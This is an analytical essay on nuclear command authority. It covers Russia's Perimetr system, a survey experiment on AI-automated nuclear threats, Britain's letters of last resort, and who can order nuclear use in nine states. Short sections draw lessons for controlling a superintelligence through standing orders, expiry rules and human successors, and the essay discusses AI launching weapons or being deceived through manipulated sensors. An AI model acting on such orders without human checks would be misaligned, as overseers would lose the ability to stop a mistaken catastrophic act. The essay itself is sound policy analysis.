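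The crew's freedom to refuse is less clear. Podvig says that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the operators had. They may have had orders to launch whenever the conditions held. Even then, if Blair is right that people had to carry out mechanical steps to launch, the crew could have prevented it by doing nothing.

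### Its status today

Blair reported in 1993 that the system was still on combat alert and that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimetr existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, said in November 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. By these accounts the system had never gone out of service, although Peck suggested in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that it "may be back".

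On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. Medvedev's remark was a threat, so it is not evidence of how the system works now. None of these statements shows whether Russia has since automated the crew's part. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged, though Russian doctrine since 2020 has explicitly allowed nuclear use on reliable warning of a missile attack.

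### Announcing the threat

Soviet leaders kept Perimetr secret, which weakened it as a deterrent, just as secrecy had weakened Eisenhower's instructions. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity". It did less damage to Perimetr's other purpose, which was to reduce the pressure on the general secretary to fire early, because he could rely on the system whether or not the Americans knew about it. Belyakov's proposal would have corrected the mistake of secrecy by notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on.

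North Korea has made its policy on retaliation public. A law that its parliament adopted on 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the system for commanding them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. In September 2023 the parliament wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution. The amendment committed the state to developing its nuclear weapons further but did not specify how a strike would happen without Kim.

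The word "automatically" could refer to a machine or to officers with sealed orders, and in the second case the law describes a form of predelegation. Either way, its trigger is looser than Perimetr's. The Soviet reserve post waited for nuclear explosions and silence from Moscow, but the North Korean law applies as soon as any attack, even a conventional one, endangers the command system. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, so Kim has an obvious reason to advertise that killing him would not prevent retaliation. But a frightened officer could mistake a limited conventional strike, or a communications failure during one, for the attack that the law describes.

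### An experiment on automated threats

Automation might make a nuclear threat more believable because it removes the person who could back out. An enemy may doubt that any leader would retaliate against a nuclear power, since doing so may bring about the destruction of the leader's own country. An automated system would retaliate unless it was programmed to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating a launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

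They tested the idea on people in Britain with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, a member of NATO, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. All respondents first read a version in which his warning doesn't mention nuclear weapons, then one in which he threatens to launch at least one at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In the human-controlled version of this threat, Putin decides whether to launch. In the automated version, artificial intelligence will launch if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on.

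Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version of the nuclear threat. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 more, leaving out the sentence that said a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024 they showed both versions, in random order and again without that sentence, to 117 members of parliament.

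| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people readier to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9 percent |
| Public, 2024 | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| Members of parliament, 2024 | No: 39.1 percent against 38.5 percent | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

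The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an effect of over 13 points on the public's belief, and describes the changes as "meaningful but modest". Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat, whether automated or human-controlled.

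Oddly, members of parliament were more willing to back down when a machine was involved, even though they found the threat no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates in that case and preferred not to take the risk. The politicians may also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested. The effect is also small on the full scale, at 0.18 of a point out of seven, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

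The scenario also had intelligence agencies vouch for the machine, which in effect told respondents to believe in it. A real government would have trouble proving that it had given up control, because it would be reluctant to show anyone the software and could gain from bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this problem, though they think even a moderate suspicion might make an opponent more cautious.

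The experiment is also hard to apply to Perimetr because the imaginary system fires first, at the sight of NATO aircraft, to protect a conquest. Perimetr was built to fire back after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, which is a much more believable threat. The experiment is therefore better evidence about nuclear blackmail than about whether a dead hand deters an attack on a country's leaders.

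Automated threats also had a drawback for the country making them. People in the first sample put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher when the threat was automated. Among the members of parliament, the difference was not significant.

### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. An automated response would take away an enemy's hope of preventing retaliation by killing the country's leaders.

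Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on nuclear policy, disagrees. He told ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and can rely on its officers to carry out a president's order, so automation would add much risk for little benefit. In his view, Russia built its system because it doesn't trust its people to fire. That would explain why the command rockets bypass local crews, but a government that distrusted its officers would hardly leave the last step to a few of them in a bunker.

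The technical objections are more serious. People have caught false alarms from early warning systems, most famously the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train an AI to replace them. An opponent could also try to deceive the system by manipulating what its sensors report, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that making AI robust to this has proved very hard. In the early 1980s, the operators of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983.

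Even enthusiasts for AI in nuclear command tend not to support letting it release weapons without human oversight. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker who wanted AI across almost the entire system made an exception for this. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France later made similar commitments. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a binding agreement among the major nuclear states and for automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI from escalating a conflict.

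Lowther and McGiffin are right that a short warning time makes decapitation more tempting. Perimetr, as Podvig describes it, addresses that problem without relying on speed. The leaders need only transfer authority before they die, and the system's crew can then retaliate after the attack, once the explosions have removed most of the doubt about whether the country has been attacked. A country worried about decapitation could copy that arrangement and still leave the decision to people.

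### The lesson for a superintelligence

Perimetr's standing order gives the power to launch to a few people, who can still decline to use it even if their instructions tell them to fire. A superintelligence ordered to act if its commander died or fell silent would judge for itself whether those conditions held and then carry out the order, with no person in between who could suspect a mistake and wait. A commander planning for his own death could instead name a human successor and have the system do nothing new until that person gave an order.

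## Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each submarine that carries the country's nuclear missiles. The letters, which no captain has ever had to open, contain orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the British state and killed everyone entitled to order a launch. They are meant for the same emergency as Perimetr, but the prime minister may decide whether to retaliate years before any attack instead of leaving the decision to a crew afterwards.

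### Writing the letters

Gower, the retired admiral, writes that "last resort" arrangements have existed since Britain first put its deterrent on submarines in the late 1960s. The government made them formally public only in 2008, when the Cabinet Office helped the BBC with a radio documentary, *The Human Button*. Soon after taking office, each prime minister gets a briefing on the options from Cabinet Office staff. The prime minister then writes the letter, and nobody else knows its contents.

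Gordon Brown wrote out his letter four times in longhand, according to Knight's *Finger on the nuclear button*, an article based on the documentary. The historian Peter Hennessy told the House of Lords that the letters lie in the inner safes in the control rooms of all four submarines, and he called them instructions "from beyond the grave" (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Armed Force*, 2013).

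Other details are less certain. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published as Andy Burnham became prime minister, describes the head of the armed forces and other officers bringing draft letters to the prime minister's office, along with a shredder for the discarded ones. It gives no source for this, and Gower says the military has no formal role in advising on whether to launch. Il Post also reports a 2025 interview in which David Cameron said he had asked a predecessor, John Major, how he had approached writing the letters.

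The letters apply only if the prime minister's nuclear deputies, usually two according to Hennessy, are dead too. When bombers carried the deterrent, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could also release the weapons as a last resort, which resembles the authority Eisenhower gave his commanders. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) calls the letters arguably much less important than people assume. They are unlikely to matter, since so many people would have to die before a captain needed one.

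### How a captain would decide that Britain had gone

A submarine on patrol listens but almost never transmits, because a signal could give away its position, so the captain can't call London to ask whether it has survived. Gower says only that the captain must complete a "most complex and exhaustive process", which has many steps and takes a considerable time.

An older version of the procedure is better documented. A Cabinet Office brief of June 1983 describes two sealed letters aboard the Polaris submarines then in service. The first, from the commander of the fleet, was to be opened by the captain if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval communications had stopped for four hours. It set out the conditions for opening the second, from the prime minister.

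The best-known test reported for current submarines is whether *Today*, BBC radio's morning news programme, has been off the air for several days. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes Hennessy as saying that this is one of the very last checks. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes earlier checks, in which the crew listens for various levels of naval and defence command. It reports as a rumour that the final wait lasts a few days. Hennessy knew many of the officials involved, so the *Today* test is probably more than a legend, but Gower doesn't mention it.

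The BBC stopped broadcasting Radio 4 on long wave in June 2026, so the test can hardly continue in its old form. Il Post says new procedures rely on other signals, including satellites, but again gives no source. *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, says its writer doesn't know what the navy does now.

Silence alone is weak evidence that the government has been destroyed. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could knock out transmitters while ministers survived, and a captain who acted too quickly might then start a wider war by mistake. Requiring several tests and a long wait makes this much less likely. Waiting adds little risk, because the enemy can't easily find the submarine.

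Even after waiting, the captain might not know who attacked. Gower says the missiles have had no targets set since 1994, though the submarine carries what it needs to strike a wide range of possible adversaries. A prime minister who writes "retaliate" in their first week in office can't know which of them will attack. The captain would have to work that out, perhaps from foreign broadcasts.

### What a prime minister can write

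Most accounts list four options: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Forces News names the United States and Australia as possible allies, and Il Post names the United States and Canada.

This list is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. Arms Control Wonk traces it to an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" who spoke to Hennessy, and later reports may simply repeat him. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it held no documents on the options and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. A prime minister, who writes the letter alone and seals it, could presumably give an order that is not on the list, such as to fire only if the attack came from a particular country.

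Telling the captain to use his own judgement is a form of predelegation, and it gives an unelected officer more power than any American commander had under Eisenhower's conditions. Placing the submarine under an ally's command gives the choice to a foreign leader, who would at least be accountable to that country's voters. The advantage of both options is that a living person decides after the attack, with some idea of what has happened.

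### What Callaghan and Healey said

James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister known to have discussed his choice on the record. He told Hennessy in a 1988 BBC documentary that if it had become necessary to use the weapons, "then I would have done it". He admitted to terrible doubts, and said that if he had lived after pressing the button, "I would never, never have forgiven myself."

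Callaghan was talking here about pressing the button himself, at a point when he felt it was necessary, whereas a letter of last resort would be opened only after his death. His answer therefore doesn't prove that his letter ordered retaliation, although people often read it as revealing what he wrote, and he may well have written "retaliate".

Harold Wilson chose Denis Healey, his defence secretary in the 1960s, to decide on retaliation if Wilson was killed. Healey never wrote a letter of last resort. In a crisis he would have joined the head of the bomber force in a bunker. Knight asked him to imagine that officer begging him to retaliate while Soviet weapons fell on Britain. Healey said he would still have refused, "because most of the people you kill would be innocent civilians". The New Statesman quotes him as saying that he "had to make you think you would use them".

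So one of the two leaders who have spoken would have fired and the other would not. Both spoke years after leaving the posts that had made them responsible for the threat, when candour could no longer weaken it.

### Whether to retaliate after deterrence has failed

A threat of retaliation is useful because it may prevent an attack. By the time a captain reads the letter, the attack has happened and firing can't prevent it, so an enemy may doubt that anyone would fire. The American Prospect (2008), reviewing the documentary, called this the "inherently incredible threat" critique of deterrence.

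Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on Britain would kill 30 million people and retaliation would kill another 10 million abroad. If the enemy knew what the letter ordered, a prime minister who wanted to minimise expected deaths should order retaliation only if the threat cut the chance of an attack by more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, expected deaths would be the same with or without the order to retaliate, because three-quarters of 40 million is 30 million. More generally, if the attack kills *D* people and retaliation kills *R*, the threat must reduce the chance of an attack to less than *D*/(*D* + *R*) of what it would be without the threat.

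But the enemy doesn't know what the letter orders and, as Gower points out, can't rule out retaliation whatever it says. If the chance of an attack is the same whatever the prime minister writes, an order to retaliate saves nobody, and it adds 10 million deaths if the letter is ever read. A prime minister could therefore support the deterrent in public and secretly order the captain not to fire.

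But foreign planners can reason the same way. If the argument persuaded every prime minister, an enemy could guess that every letter ordered restraint, and the threat would be gone without a leak. So Britain's deterrent would depend on some prime ministers rejecting the argument, or on enemies believing that they might. It probably doesn't need many such prime ministers. Even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation would be a frightening gamble, because a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads, each up to eight or ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb by the estimate Gower gives.

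The main other reason to order retaliation, according to Naval Gazing, is to keep a commitment, since Britain built the weapons to deter and deterring people means committing in advance to use them. A reader's comment under the article adds that a small attack could kill the government but leave most of the population alive and open to invasion, so a counterstrike might protect them. Naval Gazing replies that the captain would then hear plenty of radio traffic and should look for surviving authorities instead of opening the letter. That is true if the transmitters still work, but the reply doesn't explain how a captain would recognise a legitimate successor to a government that had been wiped out.

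The first argument against retaliation concerns the civilians Healey mentioned. In response to the documentary, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2008) said that members of the armed forces must take personal responsibility for distinguishing combatants from civilians and can't just follow orders. Retaliation may also conflict with official policy, because the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* allows nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of NATO allies. Once the state has been destroyed, a strike could still meet that condition by defending surviving Britons or an ally under attack, but a strike for revenge would not. The Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* asks the government to explain what legal advice prime ministers get when they write the letter.

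An unconditional order to fire seems hard to defend. The prime minister writes it without knowing who will attack or whether anyone will be left to protect, and leaving the choice to the captain or an ally would keep an enemy almost as unsure whether Britain would retaliate. The case for committing to retaliate is stronger for a public policy than for a secret letter, because no enemy will see the letter.

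Secrecy lets a prime minister follow his or her conscience without weakening the deterrent, but it also means that no lawyer or colleague reviews the final text. A captain who finds the wording ambiguous will have nobody left to ask.

### How the letters compare with Perimetr

Both arrangements let a dead leader's order take effect, but people make their decisions at very different times. The table uses Podvig and Blair's description of the Soviet-era procedure.

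| | Letters of last resort | Perimetr |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The prime minister alone, unless the letter leaves the choice to the captain or an ally | The leaders activate the system, and a crew in a bunker orders the launch |
| When | Soon after taking office, perhaps years before an attack | The leaders in a crisis, the crew after nuclear explosions |
| With what information | The prime minister knows nothing about the attack; the captain knows what he can hear by radio | The leaders know about the crisis; the crew has sensor readings and has lost contact with Moscow |
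| Whether anyone can revoke the order | A living prime minister can give a direct order instead, but can replace the letter only when the submarine is in port | The leaders could presumably cancel it while they were still in contact |

Perimetr puts the decision closer to the event, so the people making it know more. But it needs leaders who see the attack coming, whereas a letter is in force every day and would still work after a complete surprise. A submarine captain also has the advantage of being able to spend days checking, while a bunker crew under attack might fear losing its antenna or its command rockets if it waited.

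Both orders depend on the crew to carry them out. A captain who opened a letter forbidding retaliation could ignore it, since no government would remain to punish him. Another reader of Naval Gazing observes that the letters work only if crews obey lawful orders even when they could get away with disobeying.

### How long a letter lasts

Knight says the letters are destroyed unread when the premiership changes, but a prime minister's order apparently outlasts his or her time in office, staying in force until the new letter arrives. According to Pashby, the Ministry of Defence said in 2015 that letters are kept "until replaced by a later version".

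Nobody can swap the letters on a submarine that is already on patrol. According to Naval Gazing, which cites no source, Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 to learn that a submarine had sailed with John Major's letter aboard shortly before he took office. Patrols in 2022 lasted around 130 days and Liz Truss was prime minister for 50, so the submarine at sea may never have carried her letter. If Britain had been destroyed that autumn, the captain might have followed the orders of a prime minister who had already resigned.

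Cancelling each letter on the day its author left office would leave the submarine at sea without last instructions until it came home, and an enemy would know roughly when that gap occurred. Britain accepts an outdated order for a few months to avoid this.

### The lesson for a superintelligence

Each new prime minister has to write a new letter, so an old order can't stay in force for decades just because nobody remembered to cancel it. Standing instructions to a superintelligence could lapse in the same way unless the next commander renewed them. That commander would need to read them before deciding whether to renew them, though, because the system would have been acting on them every day, while a sealed letter has no effect until a captain opens it.

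The system would also need a rule for what to do when its instructions expire. If it stopped everything, it might cut off a power grid, and if it carried on as before, the expiry would have no effect. It could wait for a successor's orders before starting anything new, as it would after a commander's death, but it would have to keep essential services running. A fixed expiry date would be safer than the end of the commander's term, because a commander might use the system to stay in office, though even a fixed date would not undo what the system had already done.

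## Who can order nuclear use in the nine nuclear-armed states

The American president and the British prime minister can each order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Several other nuclear states appear to require a code from a second official or the approval of a council. But in some of them the leader also holds that official's post, or can dismiss the person who does.

In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compared all nine states on who has the legal authority to use nuclear weapons, how an order would reach the forces, and who takes over if the leader can't act. They found that hardly any such comparisons had been published since a 1975 report to Congress. The table combines their findings with Wellerstein's and includes later changes.

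| State | Formal holder of release authority | Whose consent or codes an order also needs | Quality of the evidence | Latest known change or restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody's consent; officers authenticate the order | Good: doctrine, testimony, declassified files | 2024: Defense Department reaffirms sole authority |
| Russia | President | Probably the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff, or both | Fair for the Soviet system, weak for today's | Unclear since the early 1990s |
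| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody's consent; two Cabinet Office staff authenticate the order | Good on authority, thinner on procedure | 2001: prime ministers again name nuclear deputies |
| France | President | The head of the president's military staff enters a code; accounts differ on whether he may refuse | Fair: public law, but only testimony about the codes | 2009: revised Defence Code |
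| China | Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs | Perhaps the head of a second committee, who is also Xi | Weak | 2015–16: military reforms |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably the defence minister, or another minister if the prime minister holds that post | Weak: official secrecy about the weapons themselves | 2018: law on starting military operations, with unknown effect on nuclear use |
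| India | Political Council, which the prime minister chairs | Perhaps the national security adviser, in practice | Fair: published doctrine, but no published voting rule | 2017: doctrine gives the final decision to the prime minister alone |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs | A consensus, or at least a majority, of ministers and commanders | Fair on membership, weak on who really decides | 2025–26: new command post |
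| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Nobody known | Very weak: laws and propaganda | 2022: law gives Kim sole command |

### Wellerstein's diagrams

Wellerstein draws each system as a row of figures, with political leaders on the left, a senior officer and the communications network in the middle, and the people who launch the weapons on the right. Arrows show what each person contributes to an order. A full green arrow means that a person has all the authority an order needs. A half-green arrow means that they have only part of it, so the order needs two such arrows. A white arrow means that a person only passes the order on and has no right to refuse it, although they might.

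Wellerstein's diagrams distinguish the power to start an order, the power to confirm it, and the duty to transmit it. In the American diagram, one full green arrow runs from the president to a senior officer, and every arrow after it is white. Wellerstein uses the same diagram for Britain and thinks it may also fit India and Pakistan.

He also describes a system in which the top military officer must agree for an order to be valid. No state is known to use such a system, and he thinks it would seriously undermine civilian control. He says Britain has worked to avoid it.

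### France: half a code each

In France, according to Wellerstein, the president has half of the codes that unlock the weapons, and the head of the president's personal military staff has the other half. That officer must agree to the president's order before the chief of the defence staff authenticates it and relays it to the forces.

Wellerstein is unsure whether only the president can start an order, or whether the officer could also start one and ask the president to confirm it. This hardly matters in France, because an order needs both halves either way.

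Whether the officer may refuse matters more. Wellerstein writes that the officer must concur, which amounts to a veto. Lewis and Tertrais write that he authenticates the president's order by entering his own code. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts France as a case of sole authority, because the officers around the president advise and validate but take no part in the decision. The first two accounts are not independent, since both rely on a 2016 French book that Tertrais co-wrote. All three accounts seem to agree on the facts but label them differently. The officer could probably block an order by withholding his code, but he would be disobeying the president, who could presumably replace him.

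France also has a separate "security chain", which usually involves a special unit of the gendarmerie, the military police. The chain checks that an order comes from the legitimate authority and that the forces do exactly what the president ordered. This provides good negative control, but nobody in the chain judges whether the order is wise.

The president of the Senate takes over if the president dies, with full power to order a strike. Secret emergency arrangements also exist. In the 1960s the government said publicly that the prime minister came next and then the defence minister, and experts think this order still broadly holds.

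### Russia: three communication cases

Russia's president and defence minister each have a communication case called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has the third. As Wellerstein understands it, each case can send a vote, and an order needs at least two votes. He doesn't know whether one of them must be the president's.

In Russia, unlike France, it matters a lot who may start an order. If any two of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff can order a nuclear strike, the minister and the chief could do so without the president. That possibility was alarming in August 1991, when the defence minister joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. If only the president can start an order, the other two can refuse to confirm it but can't launch anything themselves. This protects better against a mutiny, but allowing any two to order a strike means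 the country can still do so if it loses its president.

Even the two-vote rule is uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms expert and former member of parliament, who said in 2010 that there was too little reliable information to tell whether the cases work together or any one of them could issue an order. Lewis and Tertrais add that the cases are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. The cases are communication devices, and the General Staff has the launch codes. The number of cases may therefore be a poor guide to who can stop an order.

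The late Soviet procedure is better documented. Bruce Blair wrote in 1993 that no one could authorise nuclear use alone. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff were meant to confer and jointly form a "permission command", which came before the launch order, or "direct command". Lewis and Tertrais cite another passage in Blair, in which the president and the defence minister sent separate codes and the chief of the General Staff combined them with his own, so that an order needed all three men.

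According to Pavel Podvig, the Russian system lets military leaders prevent a first strike that the president has decided on alone. It requires more people and more steps for a first strike than for retaliation, a distinction that many American reformers want.

But the people who could stop a Russian president are his subordinates. Arbatov points out that the chief of the General Staff reports to the defence minister, who reports to the president. A president who expected an objection could appoint more compliant people beforehand.

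The formal rule may also fail to identify the person with real power. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, could have used nuclear weapons without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, who had no formal role in the decision.

### China: two offices, one man

Wellerstein believes that a Chinese nuclear order must come from the heads of two civilian committees. He doesn't name them, but they are probably the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest political body, and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Xi Jinping heads both, so Wellerstein says the system works exactly like the American one. He also concludes that any state that uses several posts as a check should not let one person hold them all.

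The two offices have not always belonged to the same man. According to Lewis and Tertrais, Jiang Zemin handed the leadership of the Communist Party to Hu Jintao in November 2002 but stayed chairman of its military commission until September 2004. If the rule Wellerstein describes was already in force, an order in those 22 months would have needed both men. Under the same rule, an order has needed only one man since then, because each leader has held both offices.

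Other accounts of the Chinese system describe different checks. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports a common belief that the Standing Committee as a whole has the final say. It also cites a 2003 book for the claim that a missile brigade needed separate messages from the Central Military Commission and the General Staff to launch. A 2004 Chinese military text gives the authority to "the highest command authority", which could mean the commission or only its chairman.

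The second of those messages may no longer come from a separate body. Saima Afzal, a security researcher writing in Asia Times, notes that the reforms of 2015–16 dissolved the General Staff Department and created theatre commands under the Central Military Commission. If brigades still need two messages, both may now come from bodies that answer to Xi.

The commission looks like a weak check. Xi was the only civilian among the seven members chosen in October 2017. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the decision would probably be his alone, though he might consult the Standing Committee if there was time. In a later article they repeat the usual view that Chinese decisions are more collective, but add that this may no longer be true under Xi.

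### Israel: two ministers

Israel's rule seems closest to the second signature that American reformers want. Wellerstein reports that the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to any nuclear use. Israeli prime ministers have often been their own defence ministers, and in that case another minister takes the second role. This prevents one person from filling both roles, which is the problem that makes the Chinese rule ineffective.

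The arrangement suits Israel's system of government, in which coalitions run the country and the defence minister directs the armed forces on behalf of the whole government. The prime minister has no statutory authority over them. Lewis and Tertrais trace the nuclear rule to 1967. They can't tell whether the second minister gives real consent or only confirms that the order is genuine.

The evidence on Israel is weak because the country does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1991 that an order needed approval from the prime minister, the defence minister and the army chief of staff, and later from the head of the air force too. The historian Avner Cohen wrote in 2010 that people must *presume* that no single individual has the final power. A 2017 British report claimed that the constitution requires Israeli leaders to deliberate with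 others before nuclear use, but Lewis and Tertrais could not identify the law it was referring to.

If the other minister refused, an Israeli prime minister might try to replace them. That would take time and might break up the coalition, so this check is probably stronger than one that depends on an officer on the leader's own staff.

### Parliamentary and presidential systems

Lewis and Tertrais sort seven of the nine states into two groups by form of government; China and North Korea fit neither. In Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, a parliament chooses the prime minister, who is used to deciding with colleagues. So Lewis and Tertrais expect a nuclear decision there to involve several people, even if the law names only one. In the United States, France and Russia, voters elect a president, and the power to order a nuclear strike has become a symbol of the office. France decided in 1962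 to elect its president by popular vote partly because the president would control nuclear weapons.

The idea is plausible because a prime minister needs the continuing support of a cabinet and a parliament, and ignoring them is politically risky. Lewis and Tertrais cite a historian who says that in Cold War Britain, senior ministers were meant to decide on nuclear use together, though the prime minister could act alone on the government's behalf.

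But a table at the end of their own study fits the idea poorly. Under "collective deliberation", it lists "no" for Britain and a tentative "no" for Israel, which together make up half of the parliamentary group, and a tentative "yes" for China. Russia also fits poorly, because its president may need another person's code, while a British prime minister does not. So the form of government may show how leaders like to make decisions, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop them.

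The time available for a decision doesn't explain the pattern either. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2017 that most nuclear states were freer to involve several people because only the United States and Russia were set up to fire on warning of an attack. But Britain and France, which can wait before retaliating from submarines, give the decision to one person. Russia has less time than either and seems to involve more people. This is mildly encouraging for American reformers because it suggests that a state can prepare for a fast launch and still require more than one person to order it.

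NATO, though an alliance and not a state, has the most collective rule. Lewis and Tertrais note that all its members must agree before NATO uses nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France can still use their own weapons without asking the other members.

### India: a council with one vote that counts

India set up its Nuclear Command Authority in 2003. Only the authority's Political Council can authorise nuclear use. The prime minister chairs the council, which reportedly includes the ministers of defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance, and the national security adviser.

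The documents suggest that the prime minister alone can order nuclear use, even though this arrangement looks collective. A 2014 report in the *Times of India* called the process collegiate but said that the prime minister would make the final call. The armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine removes most of the doubt by stating that the ultimate decision rests "solely with the prime minister". The ministers on the council also owe their posts to the prime minister, so they would be hard to rely on for a veto.

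The national security adviser, who connects the council to the command that operates the weapons, may be a more practical check. The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the prime minister may be unable to release weapons without the adviser. If so, the adviser's power comes from being part of the communications chain, and the prime minister can remove that power by appointing someone else.

Analysts say civilian agencies used to keep India's warheads and would hand them over only when an order came, which was another practical obstacle to using them. According to the 2017 doctrine, the military's Strategic Forces Command controls all warheads and delivery systems. If that is accurate, a prime minister no longer needs those agencies to cooperate. A former senior Indian officer also told Blair that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had acquired his own nuclear briefcase and satellite links to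 speed up an order. India has kept its council, but other changes have made it easier for one person to order nuclear use.

### Pakistan: a council and an army

Pakistan's rule is the most collective on paper. The decision belongs to the National Command Authority, which in 2003 affirmed the principle of unanimity. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran the nuclear programme, said in 2008 that the members would decide by consensus if they could and by majority if they couldn't. The prime minister chairs the authority and casts the final vote.

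Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the military is probably the real decision-maker because it has a majority in the committee that decides on use. Their own figures don't show a military majority. They count five civilians and five officers, made up of four military chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. They also say a 2010 law made the head of the division the council's secretary instead of a full member, so he may not have a vote. In that case, civilian voters would outnumber military ones five to four.

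Pakistan's history is better evidence of the army's power. Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, recounts in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, on leaving office in July 1993, handed all nuclear matters to the army chief. A new prime minister and president took office after elections that autumn, but nuclear policy stayed with the army. Khan (2019) judges that the military has effectively directed the command system since 1977. Nawaz Sharif's party promised to reform the National Command Authority before winning the 2013 election, but his government did not reform it.

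Pakistan has had a problem similar to China's. For most of the council's first eight years, Pervez Musharraf was both its chairman and the army chief, although the civilian chairman was supposed to be above the general. A civilian has chaired the council since Musharraf lost power in 2008. Pakistani officials told Lewis and Tertrais that six civilians would have to be unable to act before authority passed to a military officer.

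### Pakistan's new command post

In November 2025 Pakistan adopted the 27th amendment to its constitution, which made the army more powerful. The amendment created the post of Chief of Defence Forces, which the army chief holds automatically, according to *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). Field Marshal Asim Munir therefore holds both offices. According to Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?*, the draft amendment also promised lifelong constitutional protection to five-star officers such as Munir.

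A law passed alongside the amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff from 27 November. In its place, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) creates a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander, who must be an army general, on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the appointment.

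The post stayed empty for almost eight months, until Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza on 24 July 2026 (Geo News, *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command*, 2026). Raza had been eighth on the army's seniority list of lieutenant generals and had never served in the Strategic Plans Division (Zee News, *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*). *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (Banerji, 2026) attributes his rise partly to his loyalty to Munir during the unrest of 2023. Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk at India's foreign intelligence service, so he is hardly neutral, but the law does give Munir the role of recommending who is appointed.

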